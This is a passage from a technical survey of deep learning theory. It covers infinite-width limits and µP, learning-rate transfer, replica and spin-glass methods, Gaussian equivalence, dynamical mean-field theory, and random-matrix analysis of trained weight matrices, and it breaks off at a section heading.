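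For the same reason, the default settings of common software belong to the kernel class. With standard parameterization, the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep training stable, and at that rate the features do not change in the limit. Ordinary networks learn features because their width is finite. Theories that add higher-order corrections to the NTK can likewise describe finite networks, but Yang and Hu's result means that no parameterization in their family has such corrected dynamics as its infinite-width limit.

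The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. The nonlinearity is essential, because a linear network with one hidden layer, in which only the first layer trains, fits both descriptions. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, where an "operator regime" replaces the kernel regime. It also derives infinite-width limits for any architecture that a Tensor Program can express.

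This theorem uses a weak definition of "feature learning". A parameterization qualifies if the representation of at least one input changes by order 1 in at least one training run. The change doesn't have to be useful, and the definition doesn't restrict what the new features respond to.

### µP and the transfer of learning rates

Yang and Hu also identified the parameterization in which every layer changes as much as stability allows, which they called the maximal update parameterization, or µP. For stochastic gradient descent, the output weights start at order 1/n instead of 1/√n. Relative to the hidden layers, the learning rate is n times larger for the input layer and n times smaller for the output layer. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) restates µP as a condition on the sizes of weight matrices and their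 updates, and proves that no other stable parameterization in the family meets it.

In Yang and Hu's experiments with image classifiers, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under standard parameterization but stayed constant under µP. They also computed the infinite-width µP limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of learning word representations. The µP limit outperformed both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they grew wider. In a plot of the limit's word representations, American cities and states formed separate groups, while the NTK's representations were essentially random.

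µP is best known for a practical use. If the relation between learning rate and loss approaches a fixed curve as the width grows, the best learning rate should settle down too. Engineers can then tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one. In *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* (2021), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the training.

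Learning rate transfer took several years to prove. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as the best learning rate converging to a constant above zero as width grows, and notes that earlier justifications for multi-layer networks were heuristic. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof covers linear networks, not the nonlinear ones people train in practice.

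Experiments have cast doubt on the standard explanation of learning rate transfer. µP's rule for hidden layers assumes that the changes to a unit's n incoming weights line up with the unit's input, so their combined effect grows as n rather than √n. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that µP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training in settings such as language modeling. After that, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, keeps the changes in the representations consistent across widths. In their account, µP mostly acts as a warmup, a period of reduced learning rates at the start, and a modified warmup schedule can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise describes recent research in which transfer works mainly early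 in training and lasts longer only if weight decay is changed.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points to a different cause, the learning rate of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. µP gives this layer a much larger learning rate than standard parameterization does. In the paper's 16 ablations, experiments that changed parts of the recipe, raising that rate alone made standard parameterization transfer almost as well as µP.

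Both explanations could be partly right, since one concerns a stage of training and the other a layer. Either way, successful learning-rate transfer is weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it once seemed, because it may occur for reasons that have little to do with the limit. Comparing the trained networks themselves is a better test.

### Do networks of different widths agree?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, made this comparison with µP networks on image and language tasks. Most of the experiments used little or no repeated data. They used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for the infinite one.

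The width needed for the loss curves to agree depended on the task. On CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, networks needed a width of about 512 for four passes. Transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed about 4,000. People were already using networks of these widths.

The agreement went beyond the loss. For a fixed test image or a fixed missing word, wide networks of different widths gave the correct answer nearly the same score at each point in training. Their representations matched too. In the CIFAR-5m networks, the distribution of inputs to the units was Gaussian before training and clearly non-Gaussian afterwards, but the trained distribution was almost the same at every large width. Attention patterns in the transformers also converged as width grew. The agreement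 is specific to feature-learning parameterizations. Vyas and colleagues did not find it with the NTK scaling at comparable widths.

This is much better evidence than matching loss curves, but the comparison of predictions still averages over a test set, so it could miss disagreements on rare inputs.

On ImageNet and language modeling, narrow networks eventually fell behind wide ones, and the narrower they were, the earlier this happened. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different seeds removed the part of the gap caused by random initialization, but a larger part remained, and an ensemble of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide network. Narrow networks therefore differ from the infinite-width network by more than random noise.

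To find the source of this remaining gap, Vyas and colleagues examined the kernels of networks trained on CIFAR-5m. The eigenvalues hardly differed between widths, but the networks differed in a way that mattered for learning: how much of the target lay along the eigenvectors that a network learns quickly.

Repeated data caused other failures. With many passes over a subset of 200,000 images, the training losses of networks of different widths did not converge, even among the widest, although test performance did. When half the labels in a smaller subset were wrong, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

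The late-training gaps also contradict the universal exponent predicted by perturbation theory around the mean-field limit. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, a power law Cn^(−β) + D fitted the loss as a function of width n very well, which supports the existence of a limit. But the fitted exponents were far from the predicted β = 1 and differed between the two tasks. The limit may therefore be valid while the standard theory of how finite networks approach it fails late in training. Vyas and colleagues note that they compared widths at a fixed training time, whereas in practice larger models usually train for longer.

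### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Agreement between widths doesn't show what the limit can learn. Infinite width might make hard targets artificially easy, just as the kernel limit makes some easy targets hard. In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) rule out both distortions for an idealized learner, up to polynomial factors.

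Instead of using gradient descent, the learner starts from a prior, a Gaussian distribution over all possible weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting θ by e^(−nβL(θ)), where n is the width, L is the error on the training data, and β controls how strongly errors count. It then draws a network at random from the resulting distribution. Because a random network in the 1/n scaling outputs almost zero, a good fit to a given target is extremely rare under the prior, with probability roughly e^(−ns). The rate s, called the reduced entropy, measures the target's complexity per unit. For s = 0.5 and 100 units, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻²². Doubling the width squares this probability but leaves s the same.

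The theorem concerns targets defined on d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and networks with a fixed number of layers. Four statements are either all true or all false:

- the infinitely wide learner reaches a small error from a number of examples polynomial in d;
- a learner of some polynomial width does the same;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to within a small error;
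- the reduced entropy grows at most polynomially in d.

The mean-field learner can need far fewer examples than a kernel. For example, there are about 10²⁹ products of 50 out of 100 coordinates, so by the counting argument in the previous section, the kernel of a fully connected network needs a comparable number of examples to learn one. A small network can compute the product, so the mean-field learner needs only polynomially many. The theorem puts no limit on computing time, however. Products of many coordinates are a standard example of a target that gradient descent cannot learn in reasonable time, even with plenty of data. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training finds their learner's solution.

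One half of the proof turns a small network into a wide one by cloning. It replaces each unit with many slightly noisy copies and rescales the weights between layers so that the output hardly changes. Under the prior, only a few combinations of weights need to be fixed for each copy, and their number depends on the small network's width, not on n. The reduced entropy is therefore small.

The other half shrinks an infinitely wide network by sampling units from it. For any one input, the chance that an average over the sample is noticeably wrong falls exponentially with the size of the sample, so the sample only has to grow in proportion to d for the averages to be accurate on all 2ᵈ inputs at once. But each unit also contains many weak directions that the data have barely influenced, and together these are too large to ignore. Vaintrob and Hänni keep the few strong directions, replace the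 rest with fresh random noise from the prior, and prove that this hardly affects the output on any input.

The resulting small network agrees with the infinite one on every input, including the rarest. Few results about wide networks establish this kind of agreement. But the result applies to a small network that the proof constructs. Two networks of different widths, trained separately, will both have a small average error if the target is learnable, and they can still disagree on rare inputs.

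The nonlinearity has to be bounded, like a sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. The inputs are uniformly random strings of +1 and −1, unlike real data. The proof also relies on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit. Depth is the most serious restriction, because the exponents in the polynomial bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers, so the bounds have no practical value for a network with dozens of layers.

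### Neurons that specialize

The bounded nonlinearity also helps to exclude the case where a single unit computes something important that no other unit does. Mean-field theory handles this case badly because it treats units as interchangeable draws from one distribution. A random sample of 1,000 units out of a million would miss the important unit 99.9% of the time, and the sampled network would then fail.

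*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) proposes a way to predict when this happens. Each unit in a layer can follow one of three patterns. It can remain a random draw with no new features, slightly amplify a useful direction along with many other units, or specialize in one feature. The method estimates a score for each combination of patterns and selects the combination with the lowest score. The score also gives a rough estimate of how many examples the network needs. The selected combination depends on the width, the input dimension, the regularization and the parameterization, so the same task can produce specialized units at one scale and slight amplification across many units at another. The method is heuristic, but it reproduces several known scaling exponents for two-layer networks.

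Infinite width can also remove a feature change that occurs in finite networks. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), "mean field" refers to an approximation from statistical physics, not the 1/n limit. In the paper's theory of Bayesian two-layer networks, an infinitely wide network is an ordinary kernel method, but a finite network abruptly aligns with the target once there is enough data or the noise is low enough. The basic theory predicts roughly when this happens but greatly underestimates how much generalization improves afterwards.

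### Initialization and depth select the solution

µP fixes how each quantity scales with width but leaves the constants free. Multiplying the output by 10 at every width doesn't change any exponent, yet it makes training lazier. There is a whole family of feature-learning limits, one for each choice of such constants, and they can learn different things from the same data.

Yang and Hu describe earlier work on a toy network in which the scale of the initial weights determines which of two kinds of solution training reaches. Large initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and small ones to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose the solution has coefficients u and v for two inputs, and fitting the data requires only that 2u + v = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is u = 0.8 and v = 0.4, which uses both inputs. The one with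 the smallest sum of absolute values is u = 1 and v = 0, which ignores the second input. Both fit the data perfectly, but they give different predictions for new inputs.

The mean-field equations may have more than one solution. In Vaintrob and Hänni's setting, the infinite-width limit is in general a mixture of several self-consistent solutions, each with its own distribution of units.

In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input, and the number of blocks L can also go to infinity if each block's contribution shrinks. Two common choices are to multiply the contributions by 1/√L or 1/L. With 100 blocks, a block initially contributes about 0.1 under the first rule and 0.01 under the second. Training changes the blocks' contributions in similar directions, so each block has to change its contribution by about 0.01 to alter the final representation by order 1. Under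 the 1/√L rule, this is a tenth of what the block already contributes, and the fraction goes to zero as L grows, so each block trains almost as if it were linear in its own weights. Under the 1/L rule, the change is about as large as the original contribution, and the layers inside each block keep learning features.

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) extends µP to depth by scaling each residual block's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, while a 2025 proposal called CompleteP uses 1/L so that no block becomes lazy. The final representation changes by order 1 in both cases, so a test for feature learning that uses only the last layer cannot distinguish the two limits.

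## Statistical-physics predictions that are proved, conjectured or refuted

The limits discussed so far let the width n grow while the training set stays fixed. Physicists have mostly worked in the proportional limit, in which the number of training examples m, the input dimension d and often the width all go to infinity at fixed ratios. Some behavior appears only in this limit, and Liao and Mahoney (2025), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, find double descent the most striking example. As a model grows, its test error peaks near the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls again.

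Physicists were calculating learning curves in this limit by the late 1980s, usually without proofs. Many of their formulas have since become theorems. Others depend on assumptions that networks violate, and at least one is correct in one range of sample sizes and wrong in the next.

### What the replica method leaves unproved

Suppose we want the lowest training loss that a model can reach, averaged over random training sets. For weights w with total loss R(w), define

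Z = ∫ e^(−βR(w)) dw.

When β is large, the weights with the lowest loss dominate the integral, so −(ln Z)/β approaches that loss. The hard part is averaging a logarithm over the data. The standard way around it is the replica method, which Cui (2024), in *Topics in statistical physics of high-dimensional machine learning*, works through in detail:

1. Replace the logarithm with a power, since (E[Zˢ] − 1)/s approaches E[ln Z] as s goes to zero.
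2. Take s to be a whole number. Zˢ is then an integral over s copies of the weights, the replicas, which all face the same data.
3. Average over the data. With Gaussian inputs, the outputs of the copies are jointly Gaussian, so two copies a and b affect the result together only through their overlap, wₐ · w_b/d.
4. Let d go to infinity, so that a single set of overlaps dominates the integral.
5. Assume that every pair of copies has the same overlap. This leaves a handful of unknowns, however many copies there are.
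6. Treat s as a continuous number in the resulting formula and let it go to zero.

The identity with the power Zˢ is exact, and so is the average over data for a whole number of copies s. The continuation to s = 0 is not exact, because a function's values at whole numbers don't determine its behavior near zero. For example, if ln Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10, then E[Zˢ] = e^(5s²). Another random variable has E[Zˢ] = e^(5s²)(1 + 0.139 sin 2πs). The sine is zero at every whole number, so the two variables have the same integer moments, but the mean of ln Z is 0 for the first and 0.87 for the second.

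The order of the limits is a separate gap. The identity requires s to go to zero at fixed d, whereas the calculation takes d to infinity first.

The symmetry assumption is known to fail in some systems. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied the method to a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. At low temperature they got a negative entropy, which is impossible for a system with discrete states. Giorgio Parisi corrected the calculation in 1979 by letting the overlaps differ between pairs in a hierarchical pattern, and Michel Talagrand published a proof of Parisi's formula in 2006. The symmetric version is always correct when the training problem is convex, according to Cui, but training all the layers of a network is not a convex problem.

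### A replica formula that became a theorem

In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved a large family of replica predictions. Their model generates each label as y = φ(w* · x/√d), possibly with noise, from a hidden weight vector w*. The learner knows φ and the distribution of w*, and makes the best possible use of m = αd examples. The theorem confirms the replica formula for the overlap q between a typical guess and w*. If the hidden weights have mean square ρ, the smallest achievable squared error per weight is ρ − q.

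One of the oldest predictions concerns learning hidden weights w*, each +1 or −1, from labels that give only the sign of w* · x. The replica method put the transition to perfect learning at α ≈ 1.249 examples per weight, or about 12,500 examples for 10,000 weights. At the transition, the error jumps to zero instead of shrinking gradually.

The proof uses the fact that the learner knows the true model. The hidden vector therefore has the same statistics as any sample from the learner's posterior distribution and can be treated as another sample, which forces the overlaps to settle on a single value. The symmetry that physicists had to assume can therefore be proved here. The theorem requires inputs with independent coordinates and a single layer of weights. It describes the best performance the data allow, which an efficient algorithm may not achieve. Barbier and colleagues identify where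 the best-known algorithm for these problems reaches this optimum and where it does not.

### The loss surface as a spin glass

A ReLU network's output is a sum over all the paths from an input coordinate to the output. Each path contributes its input coordinate times the product of the weights along it, provided every unit on the path is active, and zero otherwise. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Anna Choromanska and colleagues turned this sum into a spin glass. They stated their assumptions openly: independent variables, redundancy among the weights, and uniformity. Each path gets its own random input, an independent coin flip decides whether the path is active, and a limited set of distinct weights appears evenly across the paths. With the weights also confined to a sphere, the loss of a network with H layers of weights becomes, up to scale,

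L(w) = Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) wᵢ₁ ⋯ wᵢ_H,

where the coefficients X are independent Gaussian numbers.

Mathematicians had already counted the minima and saddle points of such functions. In high dimensions, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible value, and the critical points above that band are saddles, from which the function decreases in at least one direction. This seemed to explain why gradient descent rarely gets stuck in a bad solution.

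Real networks are far from meeting the assumptions. A network with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 7.84 million paths but only 88,500 weights, and the 10,000 paths that start at a given pixel all share its value. Whether a unit is active depends on the input and the weights, and that dependence makes the network nonlinear. The model's data are also pure noise, so there is nothing to learn. Choromanska, Yann LeCun and Gérard Ben Arous themselves called some of the assumptions unrealistic in 2015 and posed removing them as an open problem.

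Later work extended the spin-glass analogy but did less to justify it. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended it to networks with skip connections. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues removed the restriction to ReLU but still described the link as dependent on "very strong assumptions". By the time *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* appeared in 2023, researchers had mostly stopped deriving explicit links and used spin glasses as a "tractable playground" for studying gradient descent. Huang and Deng wrote in 2026 that the assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures.

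The theorem about spin glasses holds, but its application to networks is an analogy. The conclusion has better support from a proof that Huang and Deng describe, which doesn't use spin glasses. It shows that in sufficiently overparameterized networks with piecewise-linear nonlinearities, the set of weights with loss below any given value is connected. This means that no ridge of higher loss separates a poor valley from the good solutions.

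### Gaussian equivalence

Freeze the first layer of a two-layer network at its random initial values and train only the output weights. The hidden units then supply n random features φ(wᵢ · x). Gaussian equivalence says that, for Gaussian inputs and weight vectors of length about 1, one can replace each feature with

μ₀ + μ₁ (wᵢ · x) + μ₂ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise for every unit and every input, without changing the training or test error in the proportional limit. With z a standard Gaussian number, the coefficients are

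μ₀ = E[φ(z)], μ₁ = E[z φ(z)] and μ₂² = E[φ(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and μ₁ = 0.50. Since E[φ(z)²] = 0.5, μ₂² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091, which gives μ₂ ≈ 0.30. For tanh, the three values are 0, 0.61 and 0.17. The errors depend on the nonlinearity only through these coefficients, so two functions φ that share them belong to the same universality class.

The replacement treats the nonlinear part of a feature as noise, even though that part is a fixed function of the input. It behaves like noise because the learner has too little data to learn it. An input with 1,000 coordinates has 500,500 squares and pairwise products, and a few thousand examples can't determine that many coefficients. The replacement features also differ from the originals, since a ReLU feature is never negative but its replacement is negative about a quarter of the time. Liao and Mahoney therefore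 define this kind of equivalent only relative to a chosen scalar quantity, such as the test error.

The equivalence also limits what the model can learn. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, combine known results to show that in this limit no ridge regression on random features, on the NTK or on a rotationally invariant kernel does better than the best linear function of the input. For example, if the target is z + (z² − 1)/√2, where z is the input's component along one direction, the quadratic term contributes 1 of the total variance of 2, so the error stays at 1 or above for any fixed number of examples per dimension.

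### What the proofs require

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved the equivalence for both training and test error. The trained output weights depend on every example, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply directly to the network's output. Hu and Lu therefore use the Lindeberg exchange principle, replacing the features with Gaussian ones one example at a time. Weights trained on all the other examples are independent of the example being replaced, so the central limit theorem applies to the output those weights give on it. The total error from the replacements vanishes in the limit.

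They assume Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on a single direction in the input, a smooth convex loss with a strongly convex penalty on the weights, and a φ that is smooth and odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z). ReLU is neither smooth nor odd, so the theorem did not cover it, and the result for ReLU was a well-tested conjecture. In their simulation of ReLU features with 200 input dimensions and 600 examples, the errors already nearly matched those of the Gaussian model, so they expect the result to extend.

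Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, extended the result to non-convex losses and to NTK features. For random features, they need φ to be smooth with mean zero, which still excludes ReLU because of its kink. Their most important condition is that the best-fitting weights lie among directions in which the weighted sum of a new example's features is approximately Gaussian. For random features, this means that no single output weight is too large.

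Replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same means and covariances can change the minimum training loss if the weights are allowed to concentrate on a few coordinates. Suppose every input coordinate is +1 or −1, and the loss is zero exactly when the output is +1 or −1. Putting all the weight on the first coordinate then gives zero loss on any dataset. With Gaussian inputs and enough examples per dimension, no choice of weights brings the loss close to zero. A network that relies on a few specialized units also violates the condition that the weights be spread out.

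Less is settled for deeper networks with frozen random layers. *Deterministic Equivalent and Error Universality of Deep Random Features Learning* proves universality of the test error for ridge regression when the learner and the target share intermediate layers, and conjectures a further universality result.

### Structured inputs

Saeed and Montanari also give an example in which the structure of the inputs causes the failure. Each input has a single nonzero coordinate, chosen at random and equal to +√d or −√d. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix, as for standard Gaussian inputs. If every weight must be +1/√d or −1/√d, the output is always +1 or −1, so its average size is 1. With Gaussian inputs, the best weights give an average size of 0.80 or less. Apart from sign and scale, the single-coordinate inputs are one-hot codes, the usual way to present a word from a fixed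 vocabulary to a network.

The example depends on an artificial restriction on the weights, and the theory has often worked better on real data. Cui's thesis reports that Gaussian formulas can match the learning curves of simple real tasks, including regression on features taken from trained networks. In these cases, though, the theorist measures the covariance of the features and inserts it into the formula. The formula then predicts how well a linear readout will do with those features, but not which features training will produce.

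### More examples than dimensions

If the nonlinear part looks like noise because there is too little data, more data should break the equivalence. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied random features when the width and the number of examples both grow as d², which provides enough examples to learn quadratic functions of the input.

The Gaussian model makes identical predictions for a polynomial in a single direction of the input and for a random polynomial, which spreads terms of the same degree and strength at random over all the available products of coordinates. In simulations with 50 dimensions and 1,250 examples, these predictions were right for the random polynomial. For the single-direction polynomial, they were right only if both the training loss and the test loss were quadratic.

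The shape of the output's distribution explains the difference. When the model learns a quadratic function of one direction, its output on new inputs contains a multiple of (z² − 1)/√2, where z is a standard Gaussian. The variable (z² − 1)/√2 has mean 0 and variance 1, like z, but is negative 68% of the time instead of 50%. This can change the classification error, which depends on the sign of the output, but not the squared error, which depends only on means and covariances.

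Wen and colleagues fix the theory by keeping the few important directions exact and replacing the rest with Gaussian noise. They prove that this conditional version gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets, so a weaker universality still holds, in which most of the features can be replaced with noise.

### One large gradient step

Ba and colleagues broke the equivalence without adding data, by training the first layer for one step. They then fitted the output weights on fresh data. They showed that the first gradient is approximately rank one, so all the units move along nearly the same direction in input space, and this direction aligns with the linear part of the target.

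The outcome depends on the size of the step. If the learning rate doesn't grow with the width, each unit's weights barely change, as in lazy training, and Gaussian equivalence still holds. The test error is lower than with the initial features, but no lower than that of the best linear function. If the learning rate grows as √n, as in µP for this setting, each weight vector changes by order 1. Ba and colleagues proved that for certain targets the network then beats both the best linear function and the whole class of kernels above.

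Before the step, each unit applies its nonlinearity along its own random direction, and the contributions together act like noise. After a large step, thousands of units apply their nonlinearity to inputs that share one component, and the output layer can combine their outputs into a nonlinear function of that component. If the target has no linear part, the first step finds no such shared direction. Cui analyzes the same setting with a conditional equivalence like the one Wen and colleagues use, keeping the learned direction exact.

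Gaussian equivalence therefore tends to fail when a network begins to learn features. It requires the predictor to be spread over so many directions that none stands out, and learning a feature makes one stand out. It can also fail when the first layer is never trained, as in Wen and colleagues' model, where the output weights alone can pick out a direction if the dataset is large enough. Still, a successful Gaussian prediction is a sign that the model may have learned little beyond the means and covariances of its features.

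### Following the whole training run

The replica method describes where training ends if it finds the best solution. Dynamical mean-field theory, or DMFT, describes the path. It replaces the equations for all the interacting weights with one equation for a typical weight:

dw(t)/dt = −a(t) w(t) + ∫ M(t, s) w(s) ds + g(t), with s running from 0 to t.

The random force g(t) is Gaussian and represents the combined effect of the data and the other weights. The memory term M describes how an earlier change in this weight affects it later through the other weights. The functions a and M and the correlations of g are averages over the process itself, so the solution has to be self-consistent. In practice one guesses them, simulates many typical weights, recomputes the averages and repeats until they stop changing.

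Physicists derived such equations for spin glasses long before anyone applied them to networks. Michael Celentano, Chen Cheng and Andrea Montanari proved a version in 2021 for gradient flow and related methods in the proportional limit. Their result is also a universality theorem, since the limiting equations are the same for any well-behaved distribution of the independent input coordinates. It assumes that the number of hidden units and the length of training stay fixed as d and the amount of data grow.

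For large widths the results are mostly heuristic. In 2025 Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani used DMFT to study two-layer networks with many units and many examples per dimension. They found that the network first learns features that generalize and only overfits on a separate, much longer timescale, losing some of those features. To get this result they took the width to be large in the proved equations, a step that the proof doesn't cover but numerical solutions support. Huang and Deng regard DMFT as the main way to describe the crossover from lazy training to feature learning, but note that whether the crossover is a sharp transition depends on the model.

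### Networks whose width grows with the data

When the width is proportional to the input dimension d, a two-layer network has on the order of d² weights, and learning them individually takes on the order of d² examples. Cui argues that with only on the order of d examples, a Bayesian form of Gaussian equivalence applies to targets that are themselves wide random networks. Even for the best possible learner, the target then behaves like a linear function plus noise, and plain ridge regression does as well as any other method. This calculation, like most in the area, assumes Gaussian inputs and a learner that is given the target's architecture.

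A theorem for d² examples exists for one nonlinearity, φ(z) = z². In 2025 Yizhou Xu, Antoine Maillard and colleagues proved a formula for the best achievable error in this case, which physicists had earlier derived without proof. The square makes the problem tractable because the network reduces to xᵀSx for a single matrix S. If the output weights are equal, rotating the hidden units into one another leaves S unchanged. The individual units therefore can't be identified from the data, and the theorem doesn't cover units that specialize.

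For general nonlinearities, Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli and colleagues derived formulas in 2025 with the replica method and checked them against simulations. Later that year they extended the calculation to deeper networks. In their theory, a learner with few examples learns only nonlinear combinations of the target's weights. Past a threshold number of examples, its hidden units begin to align one by one with the target's, starting with those that contribute most to the output. This threshold remains a heuristic prediction. Their simulations also suggest that practical training algorithms may have trouble finding the specialized solution even when there is enough data to determine it.

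## Random-matrix laws in trained weight matrices

Random-matrix theory predicts in detail the spectrum of a matrix of random numbers. Because a network's weights start as random numbers, researchers can compare a trained weight matrix with this prediction and look for the differences that training has made. The comparison requires only the network's own weights, so researchers can use it in practical tasks, where the target's weights are unknown and they can't directly check whether the network's units have begun to align with them.

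### The spectrum of pure noise

A matrix W with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 1,000 singular values, the factors by which it stretches inputs along 1,000 perpendicular directions. Their squares, divided by 4,000, are the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/4,000. If the entries of W are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of WWᵀ/4,000 is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. The actual eigenvalues spread out around 1 because each of the roughly 500,000 distinct entries of WWᵀ/4,000 differs slightly from its expected value, and these errors add up.

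In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how far they spread. If both dimensions grow at a fixed ratio c, here 1/4, and the entries have variance σ², the density of the eigenvalues approaches

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²λ), with λ± = σ²(1 ± √c)²,

between the edges λ₋ and λ₊, and zero outside them. For the example the edges are (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. The matrix therefore stretches some directions about three times as much as others purely by chance. Any distribution of the entries with the same finite variance gives the same density, which is why *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) can treat this bulk as a calibrated reference for noise.

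The Marchenko–Pastur density still depends on the shape of the matrix. The gaps between neighboring singular values are more universal. Rescale the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, and a gap of size s has approximately the density

P(s) = (πs/2) e^(−πs²/4).

This is the Wigner surmise, named after Eugene Wigner, who used random matrices to model the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. Small gaps are rare under this law, with only 0.8% below 0.1, compared with 9.5% for values scattered independently. Symmetric random matrices have a quite different eigenvalue density, a semicircle, but their gaps follow the same law.

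### Spacings before and after training

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) tested whether trained networks still obey these laws. It examined two fully connected networks and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and three larger networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19). After training, the spacings in all 22 layers tested were statistically compatible with the Wigner surmise.

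A second test covered longer stretches of the spectrum. In a stretch expected to contain 10 singular values, random-matrix theory predicts that the count has a variance of about 0.9, whereas the variance would be 10 if the values were scattered independently. The variance in the trained networks was also close to the random-matrix prediction.

The third test concerned the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the m entries of a singular vector look like independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. Most vectors in the trained networks passed this test, and the clear exceptions mostly belonged to the largest singular values. One of the networks had learned enough to classify 100% of its training images and 54.7% of its test images correctly. Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of each matrix remains random and that the learned information is in the few largest singular values and their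 vectors.

A further experiment varied how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. The spacings matched the Wigner surmise in the lazy, ordinary and feature-learning networks, so they could not distinguish the three. However, all the singular vectors looked random in the lazy network, while some in each of the other two did not.

A matrix can pass all these tests and still contain learned information. The lazy network scored 50.4% on the test images, but when Thamm and colleagues reset its second layer to the initial weights, the score fell to 42.3%. The learned change was so small compared with the random weights that they could detect it only by subtracting the initial weights, which outsiders usually don't have, and analyzing the difference. They also describe how even a large change can be undetectable when the target is itself a random network, because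 a student of the same architecture that copies it perfectly ends up with weights that look entirely random.

Whether trained weights look random also depends on the random model they are compared with. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, trained many networks on MNIST and found that a model with independent Gaussian weights fits the trained weights poorly, while a 13-parameter Gaussian model that allows correlations between weights still fits well.

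### Information at both ends of the spectrum

If training leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged, departures from the bulk should show where the learned information is. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) applied this idea to the transformers BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In all three, the query matrices, which help set the attention scores, departed from the Marchenko–Pastur law much more than the attention-output matrices, which process the result of attention.

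To test whether the departures were meaningful, they compared each matrix's singular vectors with the main directions in which its inputs vary on real text. In one BERT matrix, singular values lay outside the bulk at both ends. Their vectors overlapped with these directions by more than 0.5, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04. The overlap was much lower for vectors whose singular values lay inside the bulk.

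Small singular values matter because a matrix can encode information by suppressing a direction as well as by amplifying one. In the 1,000 by 4,000 example, every direction starts with a singular value of at least about 32, so training can mark one as unimportant by shrinking its value to 5. A square matrix has c = 1 and a lower edge of 0, so no singular value can fall below the bulk.

Staats and colleagues next sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero. Deleting the largest values harmed the model's text predictions most. But in the matrices with unusually small values, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting a tenth from the middle.

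Earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are useful, and fine-tuning seems to explain the disagreement. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned it on yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they fine-tuned first. They suggest that compressing a model this way after alignment training could undo the alignment. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because the experiment was on question answering.

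A network can also depend on the random-looking part of a weight matrix. In another experiment, a network whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random initial values reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers reduced its accuracy to chance, while the same removal left a fully trained network at 50%. The later layers of the partly frozen network had learned to use the particular random values in the first two.

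### How a learned direction leaves the bulk

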